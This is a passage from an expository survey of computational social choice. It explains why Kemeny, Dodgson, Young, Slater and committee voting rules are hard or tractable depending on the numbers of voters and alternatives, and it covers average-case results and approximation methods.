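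The order ABCDEF reverses only the three exceptions. The order DAEBFC respects the exceptions but reverses three other results, namely B's wins over D and C's wins over D and E. No order can manage with fewer than three, because the group contains three cycles that share no arc:

- D beats A, A beats B, and B beats D.
- E beats B, B beats C, and C beats E.
- F beats C, C beats D, and D beats F.

Each cycle needs at least one reversal. Checking all 720 orders of the six blocks shows that only ABCDEF and DAEBFC have as few as three reversals. The order of each group can therefore show which side a vertex is on, with ABCDEF for left and DAEBFC for right. The groups stay in numerical order because every block in a lower-numbered group beats every block in a higher-numbered one.

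Three ballots are enough to produce this pattern within a group: AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. All 15 pairs split two to one. For instance, D is above A on the last two ballots, and E is above B on the first and last.

Each edge of the graph adds two more alternatives, ℓ and r. Peters chooses their contests so that adding ℓ to a group reverses fewer results when the group is in the left order, and adding r reverses fewer when it is in the right order. In the group for the edge's lower-numbered vertex, for example, ℓ loses to A and beats the other five blocks. If the group's order is ABCDEF, ℓ can stand between A and B without reversing any results. If the order is DAEBFC, D is above A. Placing ℓ above both reverses its loss to A, placing it below both reverses its win over D, and placing it between them reverses both. The minimum is therefore W reversals, one for each member of a block.

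Each of an edge's two alternatives can go into either endpoint's group, whichever gives the lower cost. The table shows the cost above the minimum.

| Endpoints of the edge | Extra cost of ℓ | Extra cost of r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0 | W | W |
| One left, one right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both right | W | 0 | W |

Every cut edge therefore lowers the Kemeny score by W. The contests among the edge alternatives could add to the score, but by less than W in total. An extra reversal between two blocks would add W², which is more than all the cut edges together could subtract. The best ranking therefore keeps every group in one of its two orders, and these orders give a maximum cut.

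Three voters also have to produce the contests of the edge alternatives. Their ballots look like this:

| | Order of the groups | Where ℓ and r go | Order within that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | ascending | lower-numbered endpoint | A ℓ E F B r C D |
| Voter 2 | descending | midway between the endpoints | B D F ℓ r A C E |
| Voter 3 | ascending | higher-numbered endpoint | C D r E A B ℓ F |

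In the group for the lower-numbered endpoint, voter 2 ranks both edge alternatives above all six blocks and voter 3 ranks both below them. These two ballots cancel out, so voter 1 alone determines the results. Similarly, voter 3 determines them at the other endpoint and voter 2 at the midpoint. In the groups between the lower endpoint and the midpoint, ℓ and r beat every block, and between the midpoint and the higher endpoint they lose to every block. The two stretches are equally long, so neither endpoint has a built-in advantage. Peters renumbers vertex i as 6i and fills the gaps with vertices that have no edges, so that there is a group at the midpoint.

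Madarasi's proof also starts from maximum cut and gives each vertex six blocks with exactly two best orders, plus six blocks of padding. It needs only one alternative per edge, because it uses graphs in which every vertex has four edges. Let X be the set of vertices on one side. Counting four edges for each vertex in X counts every edge inside X twice, and those edges are not cut, so the number of cut edges is four times the number of vertices in X minus twice the number of edges inside X. In Madarasi's election, each vertex in X lowers the score and each edge inside X raises it, in the same two-to-one proportion.

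Both constructions are polynomial in the size of the graph, but they produce very large elections. For example, when five vertices are all joined to one another, it is easy to work out by hand that the best division, two against three, cuts six of the ten edges. Madarasi's election for this graph has 61,460 alternatives, and Peters's would have about 166 billion, by my calculation from Peters's formulas.

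The theorems therefore concern how the work grows as lists get longer. They make it very unlikely that any algorithm is fast on all long lists, but they don't show that three people who rank 100 alternatives will produce a difficult election.

### Deciding the winner and checking a ranking

Some elections need only a winner, meaning an alternative at the top of some Kemeny ranking. This task is no easier, because showing that an alternative wins requires producing a ranking with it on top and establishing that no other ranking has a lower score. Without a limit on the number of voters, the problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ discussed above. In *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021), Lampis proved that this holds even with seven voters. Peters thought that similar ideas would probably work for three, and Madarasi proved that three are enough.

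When ballots are listed one by one, the winner problem is therefore in the same complexity class for three voters as for an unlimited number. Madarasi proves the same result for deciding whether one alternative ranks above another in some Kemeny ranking, or in every one.

Checking whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking is also hard with three voters. Its disagreements with the ballots are quick to count, but another ranking might have fewer. Finding such a ranking would prove the proposed one wrong, while there is no known short proof, in general, that no better ranking exists. Madarasi shows that this checking problem is among the hardest in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. A three-member committee that is given a Kemeny ranking may therefore have no efficient way to confirm that it is right. A Condorcet winner is much easier to confirm, since that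 takes only m − 1 pairwise counts.

Instead of minimising the total number of disagreements, a rule can minimise the largest number for any one voter, so that nobody is too far from the result, or the sum of the squares of each voter's number. Madarasi proves that both problems are NP-hard with three voters, even when the three rankings are all equally far from one another, so the hardness does not depend on one voter being an outlier.

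### Other rules with few voters

Bachmeier and colleagues examined four more rules that use the majority graph. The Slater rule picks a ranking that reverses as few arcs as possible, ignoring their weights. If every margin is one vote, it gives the same rankings as Kemeny. Every margin is one vote in both three-voter constructions, so their hardness results also apply to Slater. Madarasi also shows that deciding whether an alternative is a Slater winner is as hard with three voters as Lampis had shown it to be with seven.

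An alternative is in the Banks set if it comes first in some cycle-free set of alternatives that cannot be enlarged without creating a cycle. Woeginger proved in 2003 that deciding whether a given alternative is in the Banks set is NP-complete, and *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* (2007) gives another proof. But a simple greedy algorithm finds some member of the set in polynomial time, so a group that is content with any member can avoid the hard problem.

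The tournament equilibrium set is defined recursively. A set of alternatives is retentive if, for each member x, it contains everything the rule chooses from the alternatives that beat x. The tournament equilibrium set is the union of all retentive sets that contain no smaller retentive set. *Recognizing Members of the Tournament Equilibrium Set is NP-hard* adapts its construction for the Banks set to prove that deciding membership in the tournament equilibrium set is also NP-hard.

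Ranked pairs goes through the pairwise results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle with those already accepted. The winner is quick to compute if the rules fix an order for majorities of equal size. Another version treats all alternatives alike by counting an alternative as a winner if it wins under at least one way of breaking the ties. Deciding whether a given alternative wins under this version is NP-complete.

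The table compares the numbers in Bachmeier and colleagues with the position after the 2026 proofs.

| Rule | NP-hard in 2017 for | NP-hard now for |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 4 and 6 voters, and 7 or more | 3 or more |
| Slater | 7 or more | 3, and 5 or more |
| Banks set (membership) | 5 and all larger odd numbers | unchanged |
| Tournament equilibrium set (membership) | 7 and all larger odd numbers | unchanged |
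| Ranked pairs (with all tie-breaks) | 8, and 10 or more | unchanged |

The numbers for Kemeny and Slater cannot be improved. The case of four voters is missing for Slater because the rule requires a majority graph without ties, and four voters who never tie cannot produce a cycle. The entries for the Banks set, the tournament equilibrium set and ranked pairs come from particular constructions, and a better one might need fewer voters. The case of nine voters is missing for ranked pairs because the construction for odd numbers of voters needs eleven, while the one for even numbers needs eight.

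Extra conditions on the outcome can make the problem hard even with two voters. *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (Ando and Yokoi, 2026) studies rankings whose top positions must satisfy quotas, such as a shortlist of ten with a fixed number of people from each region. For a single voter, a greedy algorithm finds the ranking closest to the voter's ballot that meets the quotas. With two voters, minimising the total number of disagreements under the quotas is NP-hard, whereas without quotas either voter's ballot achieves the minimum.

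Bachmeier and colleagues used a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, to find the smallest number of voters who could have produced each majority graph in a set of real and simulated elections. Eight voters were always enough, and five were enough whenever the graph had no ties. A counting argument proves that five voters cannot produce every tournament on 41 alternatives, but the smallest specific counterexample known in 2017 had more than 600 million alternatives. For rules that use only the direction of each majority, such as Slater's, a large electorate therefore seldom creates a problem that a few voters could not also create. Kemeny and ranked pairs also depend on the size of the margins, which Bachmeier and colleagues did not try to reproduce.

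## Rules that are hard only when voters and alternatives are both many

With no limit on the number of voters or alternatives, deciding whether a given alternative wins is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ under the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules, as Caragiannis and colleagues explain. With only three voters, Kemeny's rule stays hard, but Dodgson's and Young's become easy, however many alternatives there are. Dodgson's and Young's rules therefore become hard only when the number of voters grows along with the number of alternatives.

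This is because Kemeny's rule requires searching through rankings, which become more numerous as alternatives are added even if the number of voters stays the same, whereas Young's rule requires searching through sets of voters to keep, which do not.

### Removing voters and raising alternatives

The direct method for Young's rule checks all 2^n subsets of the voters. Each check takes at most about n·m steps, so the total is at most about 2^n·n·m, which makes the rule fixed-parameter tractable in n. The six-voter election described earlier, in which b trails a by four votes to two, has 64 subsets. Under the version of the rule that accepts ties, the largest subset in which an alternative beats or ties every other alternative has six voters when that alternative is a, four when it is b, two when it is c and four when it is d. If the same six people ranked a thousand alternatives, there would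 still be 64 subsets, but each check would take longer.

Dodgson's rule changes ballots instead of removing them, which leaves more possibilities. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, three voters submit dbca, dabc and cdab. Alternative a beats b but loses to c by two votes to one and to d by three to none. If a can stay in place or rise, it has four possible positions in dbca, two in dabc and three in cdab, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. To beat every rival, a needs one more voter against c and two more against d. Each swap with the alternative directly above a gains one voter against one rival, so a needs at least three swaps. Raising a by one place on every ballot is enough, so its score is 3.

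The table compares the general limit of m^n combinations with the number of subsets for Young.

| Voters | Young, any number of alternatives | Dodgson, 10 alternatives | Dodgson, 100 alternatives | Dodgson, 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 20 | about a million | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

Doubling the number of alternatives roughly doubles the work for Young's rule, however many voters there are. For Dodgson's rule, doubling the alternatives multiplies the number of combinations by 2^n, which is 8 with three voters and 1,024 with ten. For a board of ten people with 100 options, checking them all at a billion combinations a second would take about 3,000 years. A guarantee of polynomial time for every fixed number of voters is therefore useful in practice only when there are a handful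 of voters.

### Why a much faster Dodgson algorithm is unlikely

Fellows and colleagues proved that Dodgson's rule is W[1]-hard in n by turning a graph problem into an election. Each vertex of the graph has one of q colours, and the problem is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. With N vertices of each colour, a brute-force search checks N^q combinations.

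Their election has 2q(q + 1) voters for q colours, which is 24 for three colours and 220 for ten. A larger graph adds alternatives but no voters. Half of the ballots set the margins so that the alternative x must gain exactly one voter against each rival that matters. These ballots also have so many dummy alternatives directly above x that no useful swap in them fits within the permitted total. All the useful swaps are therefore in the other half, which contains two ballots for each colour and two for each pair of colours.

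In the two ballots for a colour, x has a series of marker alternatives above it, in ascending order in one ballot and descending order in the other. It has to pass every marker at least once, and the permitted total of swaps is just large enough to pass each one exactly once. So if x passes the first seven markers in one ballot, it must stop just after passing the eighth in the other. The point at which the markers are divided between the two ballots represents a vertex. Similarly, the two ballots for a pair of colours represent the choice of an edge. There, x passes the alternatives for all the other edges between those colours but misses the four for the chosen edge. It can make up for these only in the ballots for the two colours, and only if the chosen vertices are the ends of that edge. So x can win within the permitted number of swaps exactly when the graph problem has a solution.

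Dodgson's rule differs from Young's here because the place where x stops in a Dodgson ballot can encode a choice among any number of vertices, whereas Young's rule makes only a yes-or-no choice about each ballot. An algorithm for Dodgson that runs in f(n) times a polynomial would solve the graph problem in f(2q(q + 1)) times a polynomial. That would refute the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds roughly that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes time exponential in the number of its variables. Fellows and colleagues add that the same hardness applies to deciding whether at least one alternative can win within a given number of swaps.

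Dodgson's rule is easier than Young's when the number of changes is small, the reverse of what happens when the number of voters is small. Fellows and colleagues cite an algorithm that decides whether s swaps are enough to make a given alternative a Condorcet winner in about 2^s·n·s + n·m steps. With ten swaps, a thousand voters and a thousand alternatives, that is about 11 million steps. For Young, deciding whether removing s voters is enough is W[2]-complete in s, which is stronger evidence of intractability than W[1]-hardness. The Dodgson algorithm is useful when some alternative is very close to being a Condorcet winner, but the number of swaps needed can grow with the electorate. In the earlier example with 8 billion voters, alternative a needed more than a billion swaps.

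### Choosing a committee

A committee rule chooses k alternatives instead of one, so it involves a third number besides the numbers of voters and alternatives. Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann (2014), in *On the Computation of Fully Proportional Representation*, studied two such rules, one by Chamberlin and Courant and one by Monroe. Both assign each voter a committee member as their representative. In the standard version, a voter's misrepresentation is the number of alternatives they rank above their representative, and the rules choose the committee with the lowest total misrepresentation. The Chamberlin-Courant rule assigns every voter the member they like best. Monroe's rule requires the numbers of voters represented by any two members to differ by at most one.

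Suppose seven voters rank the alternatives abc, one ranks them cba, and there are two seats. The Chamberlin-Courant rule elects a and c, so everyone is represented by their first choice. Chamberlin and Courant proposed giving each member as many votes in the assembly as the voters they represent, so a would have seven votes and c one. Monroe's rule requires each member to represent the same number of voters, here four, and minimizes the total number of places by which representatives fall below their voters' first choices. Electing a and c would assign three abc voters to c, their last choice, for a total of 6. The rule elects a and b instead, which gives four voters their second choice, for a total of 4.

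Both rules are NP-hard, although many other committee rules are easy to compute. The single non-transferable vote elects the k alternatives with the most first places, Bloc elects the k that appear most often among voters' top k, and k-Borda elects the k with the highest Borda scores. All three score each alternative separately, which makes them poor substitutes for the Chamberlin-Courant rule, because the best group of representatives may not consist of the best individuals. In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) give an election with eight voters, eight alternatives and two seats in which these four rules elect four committees with no member in common. The two Chamberlin-Courant winners each come last on half of the ballots, but their committee has a total misrepresentation of 10, compared with 14 to 16 for the other three.

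With few alternatives, an algorithm can try every committee. There are at most 2^m committees, and finding each voter's best member in one of them takes about n·m steps. For Monroe, finding the best balanced assignment of voters to members is a transportation problem, like supplying shops from warehouses with limited stock, and standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Betzler and colleagues conclude that both rules are fixed-parameter tractable in m, so a large electorate again adds only moderate work.

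Even a small committee can be hard to choose. There are 75 million ways to choose 5 members from 100 alternatives, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 from 1,000. Betzler and colleagues proved that both rules are W[2]-hard in the committee size k, so there is probably no algorithm that avoids this kind of growth. The proof is simplest when voters approve or disapprove of each alternative and count as misrepresented only if they disapprove of their representative. It uses hitting set, the W[2]-hard problem of choosing k elements that include at least one from every set on a list. Each element becomes an alternative and each set becomes a voter who approves its elements, so the chosen elements solve the hitting set problem exactly when the corresponding committee leaves nobody misrepresented. For Monroe, adding voters who approve every alternative makes it possible to balance the groups.

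### Grouping the voters first

When there are few voters, Betzler and colleagues search through groupings of voters instead of committees. A committee of k members divides the n voters into k groups, one for each member, and there are at most k^n such groupings. For each grouping, the algorithm calculates how much misrepresentation each alternative would cause in each group, then assigns a different alternative to each group to minimize the total.

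In the example with seven abc voters and one cba voter, every balanced grouping puts the cba voter with three of the others. The misrepresentation is then as follows:

| Group | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four abc voters | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Three abc voters and the cba voter | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The task is to choose one entry from each row without using a column twice. Here the best choice is a for the top row and b for the bottom row, for a total of 4. Graph matching algorithms solve this step in polynomial time, even with millions of columns. The search covers only balanced groupings for Monroe and all groupings for Chamberlin-Courant.

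Ten voters and three seats give at most 3^10 = 59,049 groupings, whether there are a hundred alternatives or a million. The problem is easy when there are at least as many seats (k) as voters (n). Otherwise k^n is less than n^n, so both rules are fixed-parameter tractable in n. But n^n still grows quickly, reaching about 10²⁶ for 20 voters. Yang and Wang (2021), in *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination*, reduced this factor to 2^O(n), an exponential with a constant base, for the approval version of Chamberlin-Courant.

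With approval ballots, the earlier argument about identical voters also applies to alternatives. Alternatives with exactly the same supporters are interchangeable, and n voters can produce only 2^n different sets of supporters. Five voters therefore distinguish at most 32 kinds of alternative, and an integer program only has to decide how many of each kind to elect. If the number of voters is fixed, extra alternatives add only counting work. Yang and Wang describe this method for a related rule and note that it also works for Chamberlin-Courant. The method does not carry over to rankings, because no two alternatives occupy the same place in a ballot.

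Finding a winning committee under the Chamberlin-Courant rule can probably be hard even when some committee represents almost everyone well. For rankings, Betzler and colleagues gave an algorithm that is polynomial for each fixed limit on the total misrepresentation, but they left open whether the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in that limit. *Parameterized Intractability for Multi-Winner Election under the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* (2022) shows that it probably is not, by a reduction from the problem of finding a group of mutually connected vertices in a graph. The problem is manageable if both the limit R and the committee size k are small, because the search has about (R + 1)^(R + k) branches, or 65,536 for R = 3 and k = 5.

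### Elimination rules with ties

The Coombs rule repeatedly removes the alternative that most voters rank last. The winner is quick to compute if a fixed order breaks any ties, but the choice of order can decide the election. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, each alternative is last once. If a is removed first, c is then last on two of the three ballots and b wins. Similarly, c wins if b is removed first, and a wins if c is removed first. Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters point out in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) that a losing candidate in a high-stakes election might want to know whether another way of breaking ties would have changed the result.

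Deciding whether a given alternative can win under some way of breaking ties is NP-complete for the Coombs rule, and Boehmer and colleagues proved that it is W[1]-hard in the number of voters, n. Yet it takes polynomial time for each fixed n, because an algorithm doesn't need to remember the order of past eliminations. The voters' current last choices determine which alternatives remain. Every alternative that some voter ranked below their current last choice has been eliminated, and no others have, since the rule removes an alternative only when it is last on some ballot. With m alternatives, there are at most m^n lists of last choices, or a million for three voters and 100 alternatives, while the number of possible elimination orders is about 10¹⁵⁸.

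With few voters, the problem is tractable under the single transferable vote but hard under the similar Baldwin rule. Under the single transferable vote, at most n alternatives have any first places at the start, and removing the others changes nothing, so a search through the possible sets of eliminated alternatives takes about 2^n·n·m² steps. The Baldwin rule removes the alternative with the lowest Borda score, and Boehmer and colleagues showed that its version of the problem is NP-complete with only eight voters. All three rules are fixed-parameter tractable in m.

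### Three kinds of rules

Every hard rule considered so far is fixed-parameter tractable in m, so, at least in theory, none is hard unless there are many alternatives. For some of these rules many alternatives are enough, while the others also need many voters. This difference matters less when a whole population votes, because there are already many voters. Even a sample of 1,000 people has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so searching them directly to compute Young's rule is infeasible, although integer programming may still work if those people cast only a few different ballots. The number of alternatives largely determines whether a hard rule is manageable for a large and varied electorate, but the choice of rule matters much more for a small panel.

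The table sorts the rules by what happens when there are few voters. "All tie-breaks" marks the versions that allow any way of breaking ties.

| Kind | Rule | With few voters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy in both numbers | Plurality, Borda, Copeland | polynomial in n and m |
| Easy in both numbers | Single non-transferable vote, Bloc, k-Borda | polynomial in n and m |
| Easy in both numbers | Single transferable vote, Coombs, Baldwin (fixed tie-break) | polynomial in n and m |
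| Hard with a few voters | Kemeny, Slater | NP-hard with 3 |
| Hard with a few voters | Banks set (membership) | NP-hard with 5 |
| Hard with a few voters | Tournament equilibrium set (membership) | NP-hard with 7 |
| Hard with a few voters | Ranked pairs, Baldwin (all tie-breaks) | NP-hard with 8 |
| Hard only when both numbers grow | Young | 2^n subsets of voters |
| Hard only when both numbers grow | Single transferable vote (all tie-breaks) | about 2^n sets of eliminated alternatives |
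| Hard only when both numbers grow | Chamberlin-Courant, Monroe | at most n^n groupings |
| Hard only when both numbers grow | Dodgson | at most m^n combinations of moves; W[1]-hard in n |
| Hard only when both numbers grow | Coombs (all tie-breaks) | at most m^n lists of last choices; W[1]-hard in n |

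## How much of the hardness survives outside the worst case

NP-hardness concerns the worst profiles of each size, so a rule can be NP-hard and still be quick to compute in nearly every real election. How often hard cases arise depends on how voters form their rankings, and these cases matter less if the organisers don't need the exact winner.

### A quick test for Dodgson winners

Suppose 18 voters rank five alternatives: seven submit abcde, six submit cdabe and five submit bcead. Alternative c beats a, d and e but loses to b by 6 votes to 12, so it needs four more voters to rank it above b. On 12 ballots b stands directly above c, so one swap on each of four ballots is enough, and the Dodgson score of c is 4.

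In *Guarantees for the Success Frequency of an Algorithm for Finding Dodgson-Election Winners*, Homan and Hemaspaandra (2005) analysed a procedure that makes this check for every alternative. For each rival, it calculates how many voters the alternative must gain and counts the ballots on which the rival stands directly above it. If there are enough such ballots for every rival, the score is the sum of the required gains. Fewer swaps cannot suffice, because each swap gains one voter against one rival. The procedure labels such an answer "definitely", and these answers are never wrong. Otherwise it returns a guess labelled "maybe". Checking all the alternatives takes about n·m² steps.

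If every voter is equally likely to submit any ranking, independently of the others, the probability that the procedure answers "maybe" for at least one alternative is below

2(m² − m)·e^(−n/(8m²)).

The number of voters must therefore be well above the square of the number of alternatives. About 7,800 voters are enough to keep the probability under 1 percent with 10 alternatives, and about 1.2 million are enough with 100. The world's population would be enough for about 6,600 alternatives.

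Dodgson's rule is hard in the worst case only when the numbers of voters and alternatives are both large, but with random rankings, more voters make it easier. An alternative that trails a rival can gain a vote by a single swap on any ballot that ranks the rival directly above it, and the number of these ballots grows faster than the number of votes needed. With 10,000 random ballots and ten alternatives, a typical majority margin is about 100 votes, so changing the minds of about 50 voters reverses it. The rival is directly above the alternative on about one ballot in ten, or 1,000 ballots. In general, with n voters and m alternatives, the margin grows like √n and the number of these ballots like n/m, so there are more than enough of them once n is a large enough multiple of m².

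McCabe-Dansted, Pritchard and Slinko had the same idea independently. Their method, Dodgson Quick, adds up the numbers of voters needed without checking whether the rivals are ranked directly above the candidate. They proved that for any fixed number of alternatives, the probability that it picks the Dodgson winner approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of voters grows. Homan and Hemaspaandra point out that their own bound also covers elections in which the number of alternatives grows, and that Dodgson Quick does not indicate when its answer is certain.

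### When voters resemble one another

Real voters don't rank alternatives at random. If they did, an election with billions of voters and two alternatives would almost always be a near-tie.

In the 18-voter election, Dodgson Quick picks a, although c is the Dodgson winner. Alternative a loses only to c, by 7 votes to 11, so it needs three more voters. Every ballot that ranks c above a has another alternative between them, so gaining each voter takes two swaps, and the score of a is 6. Dodgson Quick instead scores a at 3 and c at 4. Homan and Hemaspaandra's procedure returns "maybe". Copying each voter a million times would not help, because there would still be no ballot with c directly above a.

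The example comes from McCabe-Dansted's *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*. McCabe-Dansted uses a similar example to prove that if every possible list of ballot counts is equally likely, both methods can keep failing no matter how many voters there are. Under that assumption, lopsided elections are as likely as balanced ones.

McCabe-Dansted relaxes the integer program for Dodgson scores so that it may change a fraction of a ballot. The resulting linear program takes polynomial time in both n and m. The relaxed score is never above the true score, and falls short of it by less than 2.72 × (m − 1)! × (m − 1) swaps, whatever the number of voters. With five alternatives this bound is 261 swaps, whereas McCabe-Dansted notes that even in the close US presidential election of 2000 the two leaders were more than half a million votes apart. With ten alternatives the bound is 8.9 million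 swaps, still small for a global electorate. With 15 it is 3.3 trillion, which is useless because 8 billion voters could make at most 112 billion swaps in favour of one alternative.

The relaxed scores are usually much closer to the Dodgson scores than this limit requires. In 43 million simulated elections with up to 25 alternatives, rounding the relaxed scores up gave a different winner from Dodgson's rule only once, in an election with 25 alternatives and five voters. Dodgson Quick differed from Dodgson's rule in 13 percent of 10,000 random elections of that size.

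### Random ballots with an adversary

Xia and Zheng (2022), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, studied elections that lie between purely random and worst-case ones. An adversary chooses a probability distribution for each voter from a permitted set, and each ballot is then drawn at random from that voter's distribution. An algorithm must give the right answer with high probability whatever the adversary chooses. Their hardness results assume, as most experts believe, that NP differs from ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve without errors in polynomial time on average.

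In their first model, voters have firm views about their favourites and vague ones about everything else. In the simplest version, the adversary fixes the top K places of each ballot and the order below is random. K can be a small share of the alternatives, such as 1,000 out of a million. The Dodgson, Young, Chamberlin-Courant and Monroe rules all remain hard in this model. For Dodgson, the proof puts a known hard election at the top of the ballots. Alternatives at the bottom of every ballot don't affect the scores of those above them, so randomizing their order leaves the scores in the hard election unchanged.

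In the second model, each voter submits a ranking of the adversary's choice with probability 1/m and a random ranking otherwise. With 100 alternatives, about 99 ballots in 100 are random. Dodgson's rule is easy here because Homan and Hemaspaandra's procedure still returns "definitely" with high probability once n is of the order of m²·(log m)². Kemeny's rule is hard in both models, and in the second it remains hard even if the 1/m probability is reduced to 1/m² or 1/m¹⁰.

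More voters make Dodgson's rule easier in this model because they add random ballots that place rivals directly above each alternative. Kemeny's rule depends only on the majority margins, where random ballots largely cancel out. If the adversary controls one ballot in m, it can shift a margin by about n/m votes, while the random ballots shift it by only about √n. With enough voters, the pairwise table is therefore close to the difficult one that the adversary designed.

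For a share of 1/m, the Kemeny proof uses on the order of m¹⁵ voters, or about 10¹⁵ for ten alternatives. The result is therefore good evidence that a little randomness doesn't remove Kemeny's hardness in theory, but weak evidence about any election that people could hold. Xia and Zheng also conjecture that with purely random rankings, Young's rule is usually easy and Kemeny's stays hard.

### When more than two thirds agree

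Madarasi shows that Kemeny's rule becomes easy once, for every pair of alternatives, more than two thirds of the voters agree on which is better. The majorities then form a ranking, which is the only Kemeny ranking and takes about n·m² steps to compute.

Majorities cannot form a cycle by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x if each contains more than two thirds of the n voters. A single ballot can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so there can be at most 2n agreements in total, but the three majorities would require more than 2n.

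The ballots abc, bca and cab reach this limit exactly, since each majority is two voters out of three. Madarasi's hard three-voter elections also split two to one on every pair. The problem is therefore NP-hard when the only guarantee is that at least two thirds of the voters, or any smaller majority, agree on each pair. Checking a proposed Kemeny ranking is hard under the same conditions. This boundary does not depend on the number of voters, as long as there are at least three.

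An election below the threshold can be hard, but it isn't always. An election decided by majorities of 51 percent is just as easy if those majorities don't form a cycle. But the guarantee requires broad agreement on every pair of alternatives, and there are 45 pairs with ten alternatives and 4,950 with 100, so a longer list is more likely to contain a pair that divides the voters.

### Preferences along a line

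Voters can also disagree strongly without causing computational difficulty, if their disagreement has a simple structure. Suppose the alternatives are tax rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A voter whose favourite is 20 percent will presumably prefer 30 to 40, though 10 could come anywhere after 20. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that, on each side of their favourite, every voter prefers closer alternatives to more distant ones.

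The ballots abc, bca and cab are not single-peaked, because each alternative comes last on one of them, and the middle alternative on a line of three can never come last under single-peaked preferences. Single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner, so it wins under the Dodgson, Young and Kemeny rules, and the pairwise majority preferences form the Kemeny ranking.

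An even number of voters can produce ties, but these cause no trouble for Young or Kemeny. Elkind and colleagues describe an algorithm by Brandt and colleagues for Dodgson's rule that relies on never having to change more than two voters' ballots. The Chamberlin-Courant rule also becomes easy, because an algorithm can build the best committee from left to right along the line in about m²·n steps. The organisers don't need to know the line in advance, since an algorithm can find it from the ballots in linear time. Real preferences are rarely single-peaked, as Elkind and colleagues acknowledge, but they are often fairly close to some structure of this kind, and some of the algorithms still work when the departures are small.

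Finding a Kemeny ranking becomes hard again when a second dimension is added. Suppose each voter and each policy is a point in a plane, with taxation on one axis and immigration on the other, and voters prefer policies closer to them. Escoffier and colleagues proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is still NP-hard, even if all the positions are known. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (2025) gives one reason, which is that the Kemeny ranking may not match the preferences of a voter at any point in the plane. If the organisers accept only rankings that a voter at some point could hold, the problem becomes easy, because m policies allow only on the order of m⁴ such rankings. With 100 policies that is about 10⁸, compared with 10¹⁵⁸ rankings in total.

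Finding a winner can also be much easier than finding a ranking. If any hard Kemeny election gains an alternative that everybody ranks first, the winner becomes obvious, but the order of the others is as hard to find as before.

### Exact solvers and approximate rankings

The usual way to solve actual Kemeny elections is an integer program with a yes-or-no unknown for each pair of alternatives, recording which comes first. Constraints rule out cycles of three. With 100 alternatives, there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 such constraints. According to *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025), the running time of a general commercial solver becomes unreasonable and very erratic from about 100 alternatives. That is well beyond the 30 or so that the search through subsets can handle. The solver is much faster if it first fixes the order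 of pairs that the majorities already settle.

The share of pairs that can be settled this way depends on the number of voters. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) reports tests with 50 alternatives. One set of rules fixed the order of 82 percent of the pairs with five voters and 98 percent with 20. The largest block of alternatives left to sort shrank from about 45 to about 10, and an exact algorithm can search a block of ten almost instantly. The paper's approximate rankings also improved with more voters. With 40 alternatives, the better of two methods was 3.2 percent from the optimum with four voters and 0.12 percent with 20. In these tests, extra voters made Kemeny's rule easier to compute, as they do for Dodgson's rule with random ballots.

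Approximation algorithms have guarantees that hold for every election. The simplest one picks the voter's ballot that has the fewest disagreements with the others. The number of pairs on which two ballots disagree is at most the sum of their disagreements with the Kemeny ranking. Averaging this over all pairs of voters shows that the chosen ballot has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. Ailon, Charikar and Newman reduced the factor to 11/7, and to 4/3 using a linear program. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy then showed that any factor above 1 can be achieved in polynomial time, but the running time rises steeply as the factor approaches 1.

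Being within a factor of two of the best ranking can mean very little. In the hard three-voter elections, voters split two to one on every pair of alternatives, so any ranking disagrees with either one or two voters on each pair. Even the worst ranking therefore has at most twice as many disagreements as the best.

### Is an approximate winner good enough?

Elkind and colleagues describe approximation as a more controversial way of coping with hardness, and suggest it may be acceptable when the stakes are low. A nearly optimal score does not guarantee the right winner, because a ranking with just one more disagreement than the Kemeny ranking can put a different alternative first. This hardly matters when a search engine merges lists of web pages, but a candidate who loses office because of it has good reason to object.

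Such a dispute may be impossible to settle under the Kemeny rule, because it is hard to confirm that a ranking is right, even though a wrong one is easy to refute. An election office could publish the pairwise table with its own ranking and accept any improvement submitted before a deadline. Anyone could check a proposed improvement in seconds, but the result might depend on which campaign had the most computing power.

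Results under Dodgson's rule are easier to check when Homan and Hemaspaandra's procedure returns "definitely", because the procedure can also list a set of swaps that anyone can confirm is as small as possible. When it returns "maybe", the office would need a fallback announced before the vote.

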